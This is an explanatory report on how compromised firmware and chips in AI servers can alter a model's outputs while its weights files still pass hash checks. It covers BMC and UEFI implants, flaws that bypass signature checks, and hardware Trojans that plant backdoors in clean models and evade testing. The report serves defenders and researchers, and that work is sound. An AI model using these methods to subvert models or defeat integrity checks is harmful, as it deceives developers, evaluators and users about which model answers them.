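# Firmware and hardware supply-chain compromise as a threat to the integrity of AI models

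## What guarantees about an AI model assume about the machine

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with a program that does arithmetic on them. Training produces the weights, which determine what the model outputs for any given input. The model runs on a physical computer that contains dozens of chips from many companies, most of which carry their own built-in software, called firmware. Firmware starts a component and controls it from below the operating system, where ordinary security tools rarely reach.

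A supply-chain compromise is tampering with a product or its updates before they reach the customer. If the product is a machine that runs AI models, an attacker who controls its chips or firmware may be able to change a model's weights, arithmetic or answers without touching the model's files.

Information security classifies such harms by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), applies all three categories to AI. Confidentiality fails when a thief copies the weights, and availability fails when an attacker knocks a data centre offline. Integrity fails when someone makes a secret or unauthorised modification that could compromise the system's outputs or behaviour. This includes modifications to the training data and the machines as well as the weights.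 The report considers availability well protected, because outages cost companies money immediately, and integrity badly neglected. This may be partly because integrity failures are much harder to notice than outages, since a model with altered weights can keep answering at its usual speed and in its usual tone.

### The parts of an AI server

NVIDIA's DGX B200, which has eight accelerators, is a representative AI server. An accelerator is a chip that does most of a model's arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU), and has its own fast memory. The server also has a main processor with ordinary memory, storage drives, network cards, and switches that carry data between all these components. A baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board, lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is switched off.

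The weights pass through most of these components. They start as files on a drive or on another machine across the network. The main processor, running the operating system and the GPU's driver, has them copied into the accelerators' memory, and the accelerators read them from there repeatedly as the model produces its answer.

Almost every part on that route has firmware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, from July 2026, gives version numbers for the BMC, the UEFI (the firmware that starts the main processor and hands control to the operating system), programmable logic chips on two circuit boards, and the power supplies, data switches, network adapters and drives. It has a separate list for the tray that holds the GPUs, which includes a second management controller and the switch that connects the GPUs. The tables name eight outside component makers: Delta,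 LiteOn, Broadcom, Astera Labs, Intel, Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. An earlier edition, *Version 25.02.5*, also lists firmware for three high-speed network cards.

These programs are large. *BrokenTrust* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2026) reports about 8.9 million lines of code in a BMC's firmware and 7.1 million in a laptop's UEFI, compared with 6.5 million for the Linux kernel in its default configuration. The counts are rough because Matrosov and Pagani reconstructed the code from compiled binaries, and the BMC figure includes the controller's own copy of Linux. Larger installations contain many more components with firmware. For example, NVIDIA's annual report for fiscal 2026 describes a design that connects 36 main processors and 72 GPUs.

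The parts differ a good deal in what they can do to the weights.

| Part | Its job | Its reach into the memory that holds the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor, with UEFI and operating system | Loads the model and directs the accelerators | Reads and writes through the GPU driver |
| Accelerators | Do the arithmetic | Hold the weights in their own memory |
| Network cards and storage adapters | Move data in and out | Can read and write GPU memory directly, where the operator enables this |
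| Data switches and signal repeaters | Carry data between chips | Handle weights and results in transit |
| BMC | Remote administration | Indirect, by changing what the main processor runs |
| Root-of-trust chips | Check or record firmware at start-up | None in normal operation |
| Power supplies | Deliver power | None, though they can cut it |

Guarantees about a model may also depend on the network card. NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client* describes a feature that lets certain network adapters read and write GPU memory directly, which saves the time of copying data through the main processor. In normal use, the driver exposes only the memory that a program has registered for transfer. Servers usually have another safeguard, the IOMMU, which translates and restricts the addresses each device can reach. But according to NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*,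 operators must turn the IOMMU off or set it to pass addresses through unchanged for this feature to work, which removes one barrier against a network card with malicious firmware.

A compromised BMC can reach the model indirectly, through the main processor's firmware. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that NVIDIA's own security researchers took over a widely used BMC and used it to read and write the flash chip that stores the main processor's firmware settings. An attacker who controls how the main processor starts also controls the software that loads the weights. Some BMCs have had more direct access. The conference talk *LightsOut* lists 2019 research in which a BMC read the server's main memory.

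### From chip design to the data centre

Years before anyone orders a server, engineers describe its chips' circuits in a specialised programming language, add ready-made blocks licensed from other firms, and use design software to turn the result into a layout of transistors and wires. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, counts the design teams, the makers of the design software and the vendors of licensed blocks among the parties involved in producing a single chip. Any of them could add a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to the circuit that usually stays inactive until triggered. In *FINN-Tro* (2026), researchers did this through the design software, inserting a Trojan while an automated tool was translating a neural network into circuitry, without changing the model or its weights.

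Mask shops then turn the layout into photomasks, the stencils a foundry uses to print the circuit onto silicon. Someone at either firm with the skill to edit a layout could change the chip. Packaging comes next, and it matters more for AI chips than for most because an accelerator is assembled from several parts. Epoch AI, a research group, treats a late-stage unit in its estimates of chip supply as a logic die, high-bandwidth memory and the advanced packaging that joins the two. A packaging house could substitute one of these parts. The test house decides which chips count as good, so a corrupt tester could pass an altered one.

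Board assemblers solder the finished chips onto circuit boards. LeanSupplAI, a commercial site on supply chains, names Foxconn, Quanta, Wiwynn and Sanmina as firms that do this work. An insider at this stage could add or swap a component or load different firmware without understanding the inside of a chip. Staff at the system integrator, who put boards, drives, network cards and power supplies into one chassis, could do the same. Distributors and freight companies then hold the complete machine, sometimes for weeks. Geography adds to the number of people with access, since NVIDIA describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia and expanding into the United States and Latin America.

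The machine can also be compromised after delivery, because firmware updates continue for as long as the server is in service, and each one changes components that the factory had set up. The July 2026 package for the DGX B200 takes about 85 minutes to install on the processor side alone if the operator updates the parts one after another. Anyone who can alter such a package and get it past the signature checks, or who has administrator access to the BMC, may be able to change the machine without ever being near it. Firmware implants, malicious code that gives an attacker lasting access, can be installed this way or at the factory.

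NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) points out that attackers cannot exploit every weakness at every stage, and places the risk of hardware Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing. Attackers face a trade-off between access to the design and knowledge of where a chip will be used. A change to a chip's design goes into every copy and is extremely hard to remove, but the designer seldom knows which copy will run which model. A freight handler knows the delivery address but has access only to the boxed hardware.

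Buyers see little of this supply chain. In a pre-workshop survey for Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), 78% of respondents from government, industry and startups reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain. The figure is only indicative because the survey covered 18 people and asked about data and software as well as hardware.

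More people can reach the model once the server is running. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the privileged positions as host, hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers), storage, network, data centre and support. Confidential computing, hardware that encrypts a workload's memory and isolates it from the machine's operator, aims to block access from all of these positions, although NVIDIA treats physical attacks and side channels as out of scope.

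### Four guarantees and the premise they share

A developer, a regulator or a customer may want any of four assurances about a model: that the file in use is the approved one, that the model behaves as it did in testing, that a particular answer came from that model, and that the logs are accurate.

The assurance that a model's files are unaltered has the best tools. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that, in practice, changes whenever the file does. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains how the company has used hashes since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its own catalogue. The publisher hashes each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which cuts text into pieces the model can process). It then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the bundle with a private key. The customer downloads the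 model, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature against the publisher's public certificate.

A successful check proves that the bytes are the ones the publisher signed, but not that the model is any good, since a publisher can produce a valid signature for a poisoned model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of check against what they call model swap attacks, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the legitimate one. The check should work well against a swap on disk. But the customer's own computer calculates the hashes, displays the result, and then copies the weights elsewhere to use them.

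Assurance about a model's behaviour comes from evaluation, in which testers give the model a set of inputs, score the outputs, and infer how it will do on inputs they haven't tried. Decisions about whether a model is safe to release rely heavily on such results.

Tools for verifying the origin of a single answer are weaker. A service usually attaches the model's name to its response, and the user has to trust the operator that the name is correct. A digital signature on the response would show that it came from a machine holding a certain key, but not which weights produced the text. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on AI systems (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), lists tampering with the output response as a technique available to attackers. It also includes the hardware manufacturer, the platform owner and the software developers among the parties whose honesty matters.

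Logs have a similar weakness. Banerjee and Aarne call for tamper-proof logging. One way to build it is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. This protects entries only after they are written, so if the machine writes a false entry, the chain preserves it. Some events are never logged, and NVIDIA notes in its study of BMCs that these controllers often run outside the usual security monitoring.

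All four assurances rest on the same premise, and a little notation makes it easier to see. Let f(x) be the output of the approved model on input x, with the approved weights and settings, computed faithfully. Let h(x) be what the machine actually returns. Evaluation is meant to establish properties of f. Users receive h(x). A property of f carries over to what users receive only where

h(x) = f(x).

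(Many models pick their words partly at random. For those, f(x) is a set of probabilities over possible answers, and the condition is that the machine draws from those same probabilities.)

For a user to receive the approved model's answer, the weights in the accelerator's memory must match the approved file, and the settings must match too, including any standing instructions the operator places before the user's text. The chips must also do the arithmetic correctly, and the answer must reach the user unaltered. A signature check covers only the weights and configuration files on disk at the time of the check, and everything after that depends on the machine. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026), the security firm Eclypsium describes the state of a running model as under the control of software, firmware, memory controllers and management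 processors. Osborne (2026), in *AI's hidden attack surface*, concludes that nobody can vouch for a model's integrity without vouching for the chips it runs on.

Testing the model on the server that the public will use closes the gap for crude tampering. Testers never see f directly, only the output of whatever computer they used, so an evaluation on that server measures h itself. An alteration that made the model worse across the board would lower its scores.

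Testing can miss an alteration that waits for a trigger. Tampered hardware can return the model's intended output for every test input and still return something else for one phrase that the attacker chose. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) reports that a simulated Trojan never activated in tests with between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, no activations in 100,000 tries means that the true rate is probably below 3 in 100,000 for inputs drawn in the same way. The bound gives little assurance here because the attacker chooses the triggering input deliberately. *HAMLOCK* (2025) describes a related design that splits a backdoor between model and chip. The wrong answer appears only when the model runs on the modified hardware, so testing the same file on a clean machine would miss it.

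Strict equality can also fail on uncompromised hardware. Accelerators round their numbers, and different designs round slightly differently, so two correctly working machines can return slightly different results for the same input. In practice, anyone comparing them must accept h(x) and f(x) agreeing within some tolerance. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that an attacker can exploit this tolerance by manipulating a model so that, for a selected input, rounding differences alone make two kinds of chip give conflicting predictions. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time without reducing the model's general performance, and every chip involved worked as its maker intended.

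### Sabotage and subversion

How much the gap between h and f matters depends on how an attacker uses it. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity into two types. Model sabotage makes a model worse, for instance less intelligent or slower to run. Model subversion embeds malicious behaviour so that the model advances the attacker's interests.

They expect sabotage to be fairly easy to catch, because benchmarks and performance monitoring can detect a general decline. Subversion covers a wider range, with systematic political bias at the mild end, which evaluators can find by asking enough political questions. Basic backdoors are harder to detect because the behaviour appears only with a chosen trigger. Their example is a coding model that introduces subtle vulnerabilities when it recognises a government codebase. They place what they call sophisticated secret loyalties at the far end,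 where a model schemes on an attacker's behalf across many situations without a trigger. They think models may become capable of that in the near future.

In their account, the main route to all of this is poisoned training data, which corrupts f. The machine faithfully runs the weights the developer made and signed, but the result is still bad. A compromised machine instead leaves f unchanged and makes h differ from it, so cleaning the data or inspecting the weights file doesn't help.

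They worry less about direct changes to the weights, on the ground that such changes leave clear traces. Setting many weights to zero is visible in the file, and adding random noise causes a jump in the model's measured error, which stands out against the checkpoints that developers save during training. This argument is sound for clumsy edits to stored files. It is much weaker for a small, deliberate edit, and it hardly applies to a change that exists only in an accelerator's memory after loading, or only in the chip's arithmetic, because the stored file is then clean and comparing it with old checkpoints reveals nothing. A chip that swaps one answer for another when triggered can imitate a basic backdoor, but a secret loyalty that involves long-running scheming would have to come from the weights, and an attacker would probably need to replace most of the model to produce it.

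### Thompson's argument

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes a tampered compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this change, so he added another that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then remove both from the source, and any compiler built from that clean source with the tampered compiler would still carry the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" would protect against code from people one has no reason to trust. He thought the same attack could use any program that handles other programs, down to the microcode inside a processor, and would be harder to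 detect at each lower level. Hashing or studying a model's weights is source-level scrutiny in his sense, and the firmware that loads them is several levels lower.

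## How tampered firmware enters a server and stays there

A server runs several layers of firmware before it loads an operating system. On many machines, each layer checks the next one's digital signature before handing over control. An implant can survive wherever a check is missing or flawed.

### From mains power to the operating system

The BMC boots from its own flash chip (memory that keeps its contents without power) as soon as someone plugs the server in, before an administrator switches on the rest of the machine. On well-protected servers, code fixed in the BMC's silicon or in a separate root-of-trust chip checks the signature on the BMC's firmware before it runs. A root of trust is the component that has to be trusted because nothing starts earlier that could check it. A separate root-of-trust chip often verifies the UEFI as well, and holds the main processor in reset until the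 UEFI passes. Many older boards have no such chip, and their BMCs run whatever firmware is in flash.

The main processor has a similar check, which Intel calls Boot Guard and AMD calls Platform Secure Boot. The factory burns a hash of the server maker's public key permanently into the silicon. At each start, the processor checks the key that comes with the firmware against this hash, then uses the key to verify the first part of the UEFI. Server makers have to enable the feature, and not all of them do.

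The UEFI then sets up the memory and looks for attached devices. Network cards and storage adapters may supply their own start-up drivers, which the UEFI also runs. Finally, it chooses a boot source, such as a local drive or another machine on the network.

At this point Secure Boot, a feature of the UEFI, checks the signature on each program that the UEFI loads from outside its own image, such as a network card's driver or the program that loads the operating system. The UEFI runs a program only if its signature matches a list of accepted keys and the program is not on a list of forbidden programs. The loader then checks the operating system's kernel, and a strictly configured kernel checks its drivers, including the one for the GPUs. Secure Boot does not check a model's weights, which are loaded later as ordinary data.

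As with signed model files, a valid signature does not rule out flaws in what was signed. BlackLotus, malware that the Slovak security firm ESET analysed in March 2023, got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows machines by installing an old Microsoft boot program with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw more than a year earlier but had not yet put the old version on the forbidden list, so Secure Boot still accepted its genuine signature.

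Secure Boot also depends on the UEFI being intact, because the UEFI contains the code that does the checking, and the setting that turns Secure Boot on is stored in the same flash chip. NVIDIA's researchers, who had taken over a BMC, confirmed that they could disable Secure Boot by writing to that chip. Secure Boot does not check the BMC's own firmware. Many servers also record a measurement (a hash) of each boot stage for remote attestation, but this does not stop a tampered stage from running.

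### Why a clean reinstallation leaves an implant in place

An administrator who suspects an intrusion usually erases or replaces the drives and installs a fresh operating system. The UEFI and BMC firmware is stored in flash chips on the circuit board, so neither step changes it. When the server restarts, the UEFI firmware runs before anything on the disk, and an implant in it can infect the new system by writing a file to the drive or altering the kernel in memory as it loads.

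Overwriting the flash chip with a clean image should remove the implant, but the update program normally runs on the BMC or the main processor, and the implant may control either. The conference talk *LightsOut* lists one such implant, iLOBleed, as resident in the BMC of HPE servers. The Iranian security firm Amnpardaz, which reported iLOBleed in 2021, found that it blocked firmware updates while displaying messages that they had succeeded. To be sure of removing such an implant, an operator has to write to the chip with external equipment or replace the board.

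Security software in the operating system can't easily detect any of this, because it starts after the firmware has run and relies on the kernel for information about the machine. A UEFI implant can change the kernel or leave code in System Management Mode, a processor mode whose memory the operating system cannot read.

A BMC is even harder to inspect because it has its own processor, memory and network connection. Cloudflare, a company that runs a worldwide network of servers, explains in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that the controller has several links to the host, through which it can update the UEFI or cut the power. Security software on the host cannot inspect the inside of the controller. Some products check the UEFI's flash chip for changes, and one of them led to the discovery of MoonBounce, an implant described below. These scanners cover the UEFI much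 better than BMCs.

### Tampered images and vendor updates

Tampering with a factory image or a vendor's update could reach the most machines with the least effort per machine, since one altered image goes to many customers. It is also the hardest attack to carry out, because the attacker needs access to the vendor's build system or signing key, or a way to get an altered image past the signature check.

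Deliberate tampering is hard to prove. On an Eclypsium podcast, the hosts discussed research by another firm, VulnCheck, into ZBTLink router firmware that allegedly shipped with a backdoor based on an old GitHub project. They debated whether this was a supply-chain compromise, vendor negligence or an intentional backdoor. In such cases, the code alone may not show which explanation is correct.

Firmer evidence shows that signature checks on updates can fail. NVIDIA's researchers found a flaw (CVE-2024-10237) in how BMCs from the server maker Supermicro authenticated new firmware. Supermicro issued a fix, but the firmware security company Binarly (2025) then found a way around it (CVE-2025-7937) and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (CVE-2025-6198).

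All of these were design flaws, and the cryptography was sound. The BMC used a table inside the update image to determine which regions of the image the signature covered. An attacker could supply a false table, so that the BMC verified an untouched copy of the genuine code and then installed different code. Binarly also found that an attacker could use CVE-2025-6198 to bypass the BMC's root of trust, which is meant to detect tampered firmware at start-up.

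An attacker needs administrator access to the BMC before using either flaw, so the flaws are more worrying as a way to stay on a server than as a way to enter it. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes the attack as trivial for someone with such access and says the gain is persistence. It also describes an attack that requires no prior access to the victim. If attackers broke into the servers that host firmware updates, they could replace the genuine images, and "no verification on the BMC side would prevent the malicious updates". When the flaws became public in September 2025, Supermicro said it had updated its BMC firmware and was still validating the affected products. There seems to be no public count of the servers running the fixed versions.

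### Flaws exploited after delivery

Attackers who cannot reach the vendor can tamper with a server's firmware once it is in use. The evidence is strongest for this route, and much of it concerns baseboard management controllers (BMCs).

NVIDIA's researchers took over the BMC firmware without access to its source code. They worked out how it functioned from a device image, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits, which they first presented at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. The login protocol leaked a hash of the password to anyone who supplied a valid username, a weakness that researchers had identified in 2013, and small differences in response time revealed which usernames were valid. The firmware encrypted its users' passwords but stored the keys alongside them. It also lacked several standard modern protections against memory attacks.

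The attacker's main task was to reach the BMC's management interface over the network. One flaw let an attacker run code during a login attempt, before giving any password, while several others required BMC credentials. The researchers used the BMC's remote keyboard and screen to change the server's boot options and got a command line on the host without a user account there. Secure Boot was off on that machine, but the researchers note that an attacker could have turned it off through the same interface unless the UEFI settings had a password.

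The firmware came from American Megatrends (AMI), which supplies many server makers. AMI patched the flaws and coordinated the fixes with its customers, while NVIDIA published its own vulnerability identifiers in parallel so that NVIDIA's customers could act sooner. It is unclear how many servers received the patches. Eclypsium estimates in *BMC&C: Lights Out Forever* that AMI's firmware runs in hundreds of thousands of servers, and notes that data centres tend to standardise on one configuration, so thousands of machines may share a flaw. Eclypsium did much of its research using AMI source code that had leaked online, and attackers could do the same.

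Binarly's *Old But Gold* (2023) describes vulnerabilities in Supermicro's baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that could let a remote attacker take over the controller and then the host, and then move through the network.

Attackers have exploited at least one flaw of this kind. In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085 in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware. The flaw let anyone who could reach the management interface skip the login, and it received the maximum severity score of 10. On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, making it the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA did not say who had used it, against whom or for what purpose, so the listing does not show that anyone has attacked an AI developer in this way.

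The server models that Eclypsium confirmed as vulnerable to the flaw include HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight NVIDIA accelerators. Operators are supposed to keep management interfaces on an isolated network, where most outsiders couldn't reach them, but Eclypsium found more than 1,000 potentially exposed servers on the open internet. AMI sent its fix to server makers, and customers had to wait for their server's maker to pass it on. HPE and Lenovo were among the first to do so.

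### The EDK II flaw

A flaw made public in October 2026 could affect many machines because it is in EDK II, the open-source code from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware. The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part that lets a machine boot over the network. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) traces it to a faulty length calculation written in April 2008, which lets oversized error messages overflow a fixed area of memory. The overflow will at least crash the machine, and an attacker who knows which firmware build it runs can execute code before the operating system loads.

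Two AI systems found the flaw independently. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a review pipeline built on its Gemini models, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone. Anthropic's model also wrote a fix, which the company's researchers checked before sending it to the maintainers. The package containing the flaw had had no designated maintainer of its own since mid-2023.

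In a laboratory test, Google's engineers used the flaw to patch the UEFI's signature checks in memory. The machine then loaded an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on, so an administrator looking at the settings would have seen nothing wrong.

The attacker needs no password but must be able to send network traffic to the server during the short time it is booting over the network. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, adds that the attack must be tuned to the target's hardware and requires some inside knowledge. These conditions make the risk to a home computer slight. Data centres are more exposed because they routinely install and recover servers over the network. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) also reports that many servers try network boot first every time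 they power on. An intruder who already controls one machine on the installation network could wait for other servers on it to restart.

The attack code runs once and disappears at the next restart. But it can install other code that runs early in every later start, according to the Ars Technica report reproduced in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). The flaw gives the attacker initial access, but the attacker still needs somewhere to store that code.

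The discoverers had planned to keep the bug secret until January 2027 to give manufacturers time to respond. But AMI published a description and a fix in September, and EDK II's maintainers published their advisory on 22 October. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported at the start of December that exploit code had appeared in three public repositories, though nobody had reported a real attack.

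By then, fixes were available for some servers but not others. EDK II's maintainers had merged the fix on 15 October, and HPE had corrected firmware for several server families by mid-November. Supermicro was releasing fixes model by model and, for many older boards, only on request. AMD referred customers to their hardware makers. Some Linux distributions were updating a software version of UEFI, but this update protects only virtual machines, not the physical servers they run on.

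### Why patches arrive late

Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, and ThreatRoundup reports the company's estimate of 6 to 12 months or more for critical UEFI fixes. The delay arises because a correction to the shared source code does not protect a server until its maker has built, tested and signed new firmware for that model and the operator has installed it (Reyes, 2026, *AI found 18-year-old EDK II flaw that can bypass Secure Boot*).

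Known firmware flaws can remain on servers for years because fixes don't reach them or are never issued. Pantsdown, a BMC flaw made public in 2019, came from debugging controls that the maker of a widely used BMC chip had left exposed. Three years later, SC Media reported that Eclypsium had found the flaw still open on servers from Quanta. Binarly (2024) found a flaw almost six years old in the web server in the BMC of an Intel server product. Intel replied that the product had reached end of life and would get no more updates.

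Operators also have reason to hesitate before installing firmware updates. The hosts of Eclypsium's podcast describe large bundled updates that fix a few vulnerabilities but also change configurations and cause compatibility problems, so a cautious operator has to retest everything. One host argues that AI may speed up finding bugs more than fixing them. The EDK II case fits that view, since an AI model wrote a fix within weeks and manufacturers and operators accounted for most of the remaining delay.

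### Implants left by an earlier tenant

Cloud companies rent out whole physical servers as well as virtual machines. A customer who rents a whole server usually gets full administrator rights on it, and may be able to change its firmware from the operating system. Cloudflare notes that malware can reach a baseboard management controller (BMC) from its own host through the internal connections between them. When the rental ends, the provider wipes the disks and gives the machine to someone else. If it doesn't also restore the firmware, any changes the previous customer made to it will still be there for the next one.

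In 2019, in research it called Cloudborne, Eclypsium tested whether a firmware change would persist between rentals of a server on IBM's SoftLayer cloud. Its researchers rented a server, made a harmless one-bit change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC), created an extra BMC user account and returned the machine. When they rented the same machine again, IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the firmware change.

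An attacker using this route needs only a credit card and a BMC that accepts altered firmware from its host, not a stolen password or a vulnerability in the vendor's network. The attacker cannot normally choose who rents the machine next, but could improve the odds of reaching an AI company by renting the kinds of server that AI companies use.

IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on every returned server before renting it out again, including servers that reported being up to date. This is a good remedy as long as the rewriting does not depend on the BMC, which may be compromised. Amazon goes further by using a dedicated chip in its servers to block the customer's software from writing to the firmware. Customers who rent a virtual machine generally have no direct access to the BMC, so to tamper with its firmware they would first have to break out of the hypervisor. It is harder to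 establish what smaller companies that rent out GPU servers do, and a customer has little means of checking from inside the rented machine.

### Implants found in real attacks

Security researchers have found working firmware implants on victims' computers. In September 2018, ESET reported LoJax, the first UEFI implant found in a real attack. Kaspersky reported MoonBounce in January 2022 and CosmicStrand that July.

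| Implant | Location | Effect at start-up | How it got there |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoJax | UEFI flash chip | Wrote a malicious program back to the Windows disk | Attackers with control of Windows rewrote the chip |
| MoonBounce | UEFI flash chip | Altered Windows in memory, leaving no file on the disk | Unknown, probably remote access |
| CosmicStrand | UEFI flash chip on Asus and Gigabyte boards | Altered the Windows kernel in memory and fetched more code | Unknown |

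Once LoJax's operators had access to a computer, they used a legitimate, signed driver to read the firmware image from its flash chip, added their own module and wrote the image back. This worked where the computer's maker had not set the chip's write protection properly. Secure Boot did not check the added module because it checks only code from outside the UEFI image. A hardware check such as Boot Guard could have detected the change.

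CosmicStrand is the only one of these implants with any hint of a supply-chain origin. The Chinese firm Qihoo 360 described an early version in 2017, and its report suggested that one victim had bought a second-hand motherboard with the implant already on it. Kaspersky could not confirm this. The victims it identified were private individuals in China, Vietnam, Iran and Russia, which would be odd for a carefully targeted operation.

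All three ran on Windows computers, and researchers have not reported any of them on an AI server. But MoonBounce and CosmicStrand could change an operating system's kernel in memory while the copy on disk stayed clean, and an attacker who wanted to interfere with the loading of a model's weights would need the same ability on Linux. Most of the extra work would be figuring out what to change in the kernel. iLOBleed, which was found on real servers, shows that attackers have also compromised BMC firmware.

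### The cryptography behind firmware signatures

Firmware signatures work like those on model files, with a private key for signing and a public key for checking. Most devices use either RSA or ECDSA (which is based on elliptic curves). Both are secure only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve.

Someone who steals a maker's private key can sign malicious firmware without breaking the signature scheme. In 2023, extortionists who had broken into the computer maker MSI published some of its signing keys, including keys for Boot Guard. MSI could not revoke the Boot Guard keys on computers it had already sold, because the hash of the public key had been burned into the silicon at the factory. Breaking the signature scheme would be much worse, because an attacker could then forge signatures from every maker that used it.

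How hard it would be to replace a key or signature scheme depends on where the signature is checked. Secure Boot keeps its accepted keys in flash memory, so an update can change them, but the process is slow. Microsoft began replacing its 2011 Secure Boot certificates in early 2024, before the first were due to expire in June 2026, and had to coordinate with hardware makers throughout. The earliest checks in the boot process are even harder to change, because the key's hash and the code that verifies signatures may both be permanent parts of the chip. If that code supports only RSA, an update can't add another scheme.

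In its 2022 plan for moving to cryptography that can resist quantum computers, the US National Security Agency told the makers of national security systems to start with software and firmware signing. It recommended signatures built only from hash functions, which don't depend on the mathematical problems behind RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for newer data-centre chips, can also require two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both.

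In December 2026, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, though they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic and OpenAI had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to the findings.

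This does not mean that anyone can now forge a firmware signature. The details are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaknesses affect signatures or, if they do, which schemes and key lengths. A forger would also still have to deliver the firmware through a compromised update server or administrator access to a BMC, so existing protections on those routes would remain somewhat useful.

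The statements do weaken the case for leaving firmware signatures until last. Signatures may seem less urgent than encryption because they are safe until forgery becomes possible, whereas an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. But a website can change its cryptography with a software update, while a server whose first signature check is fixed in silicon needs a new chip. AI companies are installing such servers now and intend to use them for years.

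## How an altered chip can carry a backdoor into a clean model

A signature check built into a chip protects a server only if the chip works as its designers intended. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuit itself, so no update or reinstallation can remove it. The US Department of Defense first discussed the threat publicly in 2005, according to Puschner, Moos and colleagues in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), and by 2018 researchers were proposing Trojans aimed at neural networks.

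### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan has two parts, a trigger and a payload. The trigger is a small circuit that detects a condition, such as a particular number on a group of wires or a counter reaching a set value. The payload is the circuit that acts when the condition is met. It might leak a key, shut down the chip or, on an accelerator, change a number partway through a model's calculations.

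Factory tests look mainly for manufacturing defects, such as a broken wire or a transistor stuck in one state. Engineers generate the test inputs from the intended design, so no test targets a circuit that the design doesn't contain, and a test can set off a Trojan only by chance. Suppose the trigger needs one specific pattern on 32 wires. There are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible patterns. The chance that at least one of a million random tests produces the right one is

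1 − (1 − 1/2^32)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 1 in 4,300. For an even chance, the tester would need about 3 billion random tests. A tester who could run a billion per second would need only three seconds, so a careful attacker would choose a longer pattern. With 64 wires, the same tester would need about 400 years.

A trigger can also depend on time. The Trojan in *FINN-Tro*, which a corrupted design tool adds to an accelerator, counts how many inputs the chip has processed and acts on the fifth. The tool's own verification step checks the accelerator with a single input and resets it each time, so the count never reaches five.

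### Backdoors entirely inside the chip

*FINN-Tro* reports running its Trojan on a real FPGA board. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, so it often stands in for custom silicon. In the harshest setting, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 93% to 10%, while speed barely changed. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the Trojan counts inputs without examining their contents. The paper leaves triggers that respond to a chosen input for future work.

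*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) describes a working hardware Trojan that backdoors a model as it runs on an accelerator. Engineers usually finish an accelerator before the model it will run exists, so the Trojan is programmable and contains no replacement weights when it is added to the design. Later, the attacker extracts the model from a machine in use, works out which weights to replace, and loads the replacements into the Trojan. When the accelerator fetches the original weights from memory, the Trojan detects their address and substitutes the replacements. The model file never changes, so it still passes a hash check.

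They put this Trojan into a commercial accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA board with a model that recognises traffic signs. A patch covering 6.25% of the image made the system classify a stop sign as a right-of-way sign. With 30 weights replaced, the attack succeeded 78% of the time, and replacing more raised the rate to only about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 94%, the same as for the unaltered model on that hardware.

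The attacker needs to succeed first in the supply chain and then on the deployed machine. Warnecke and colleagues think this is realistic for nation states and multinational corporations. They note that different people could carry out the two steps without knowing the details of each other's work.

### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

*HAMLOCK*, from October 2025, splits the backdoor between the chip and the model, which makes the hardware part much simpler. Its threat model covers custom chips for devices such as cameras and vehicles, and excludes GPUs. The attacker is a hardware supplier that receives a customer's model to fit it to a chip, and so can alter both.

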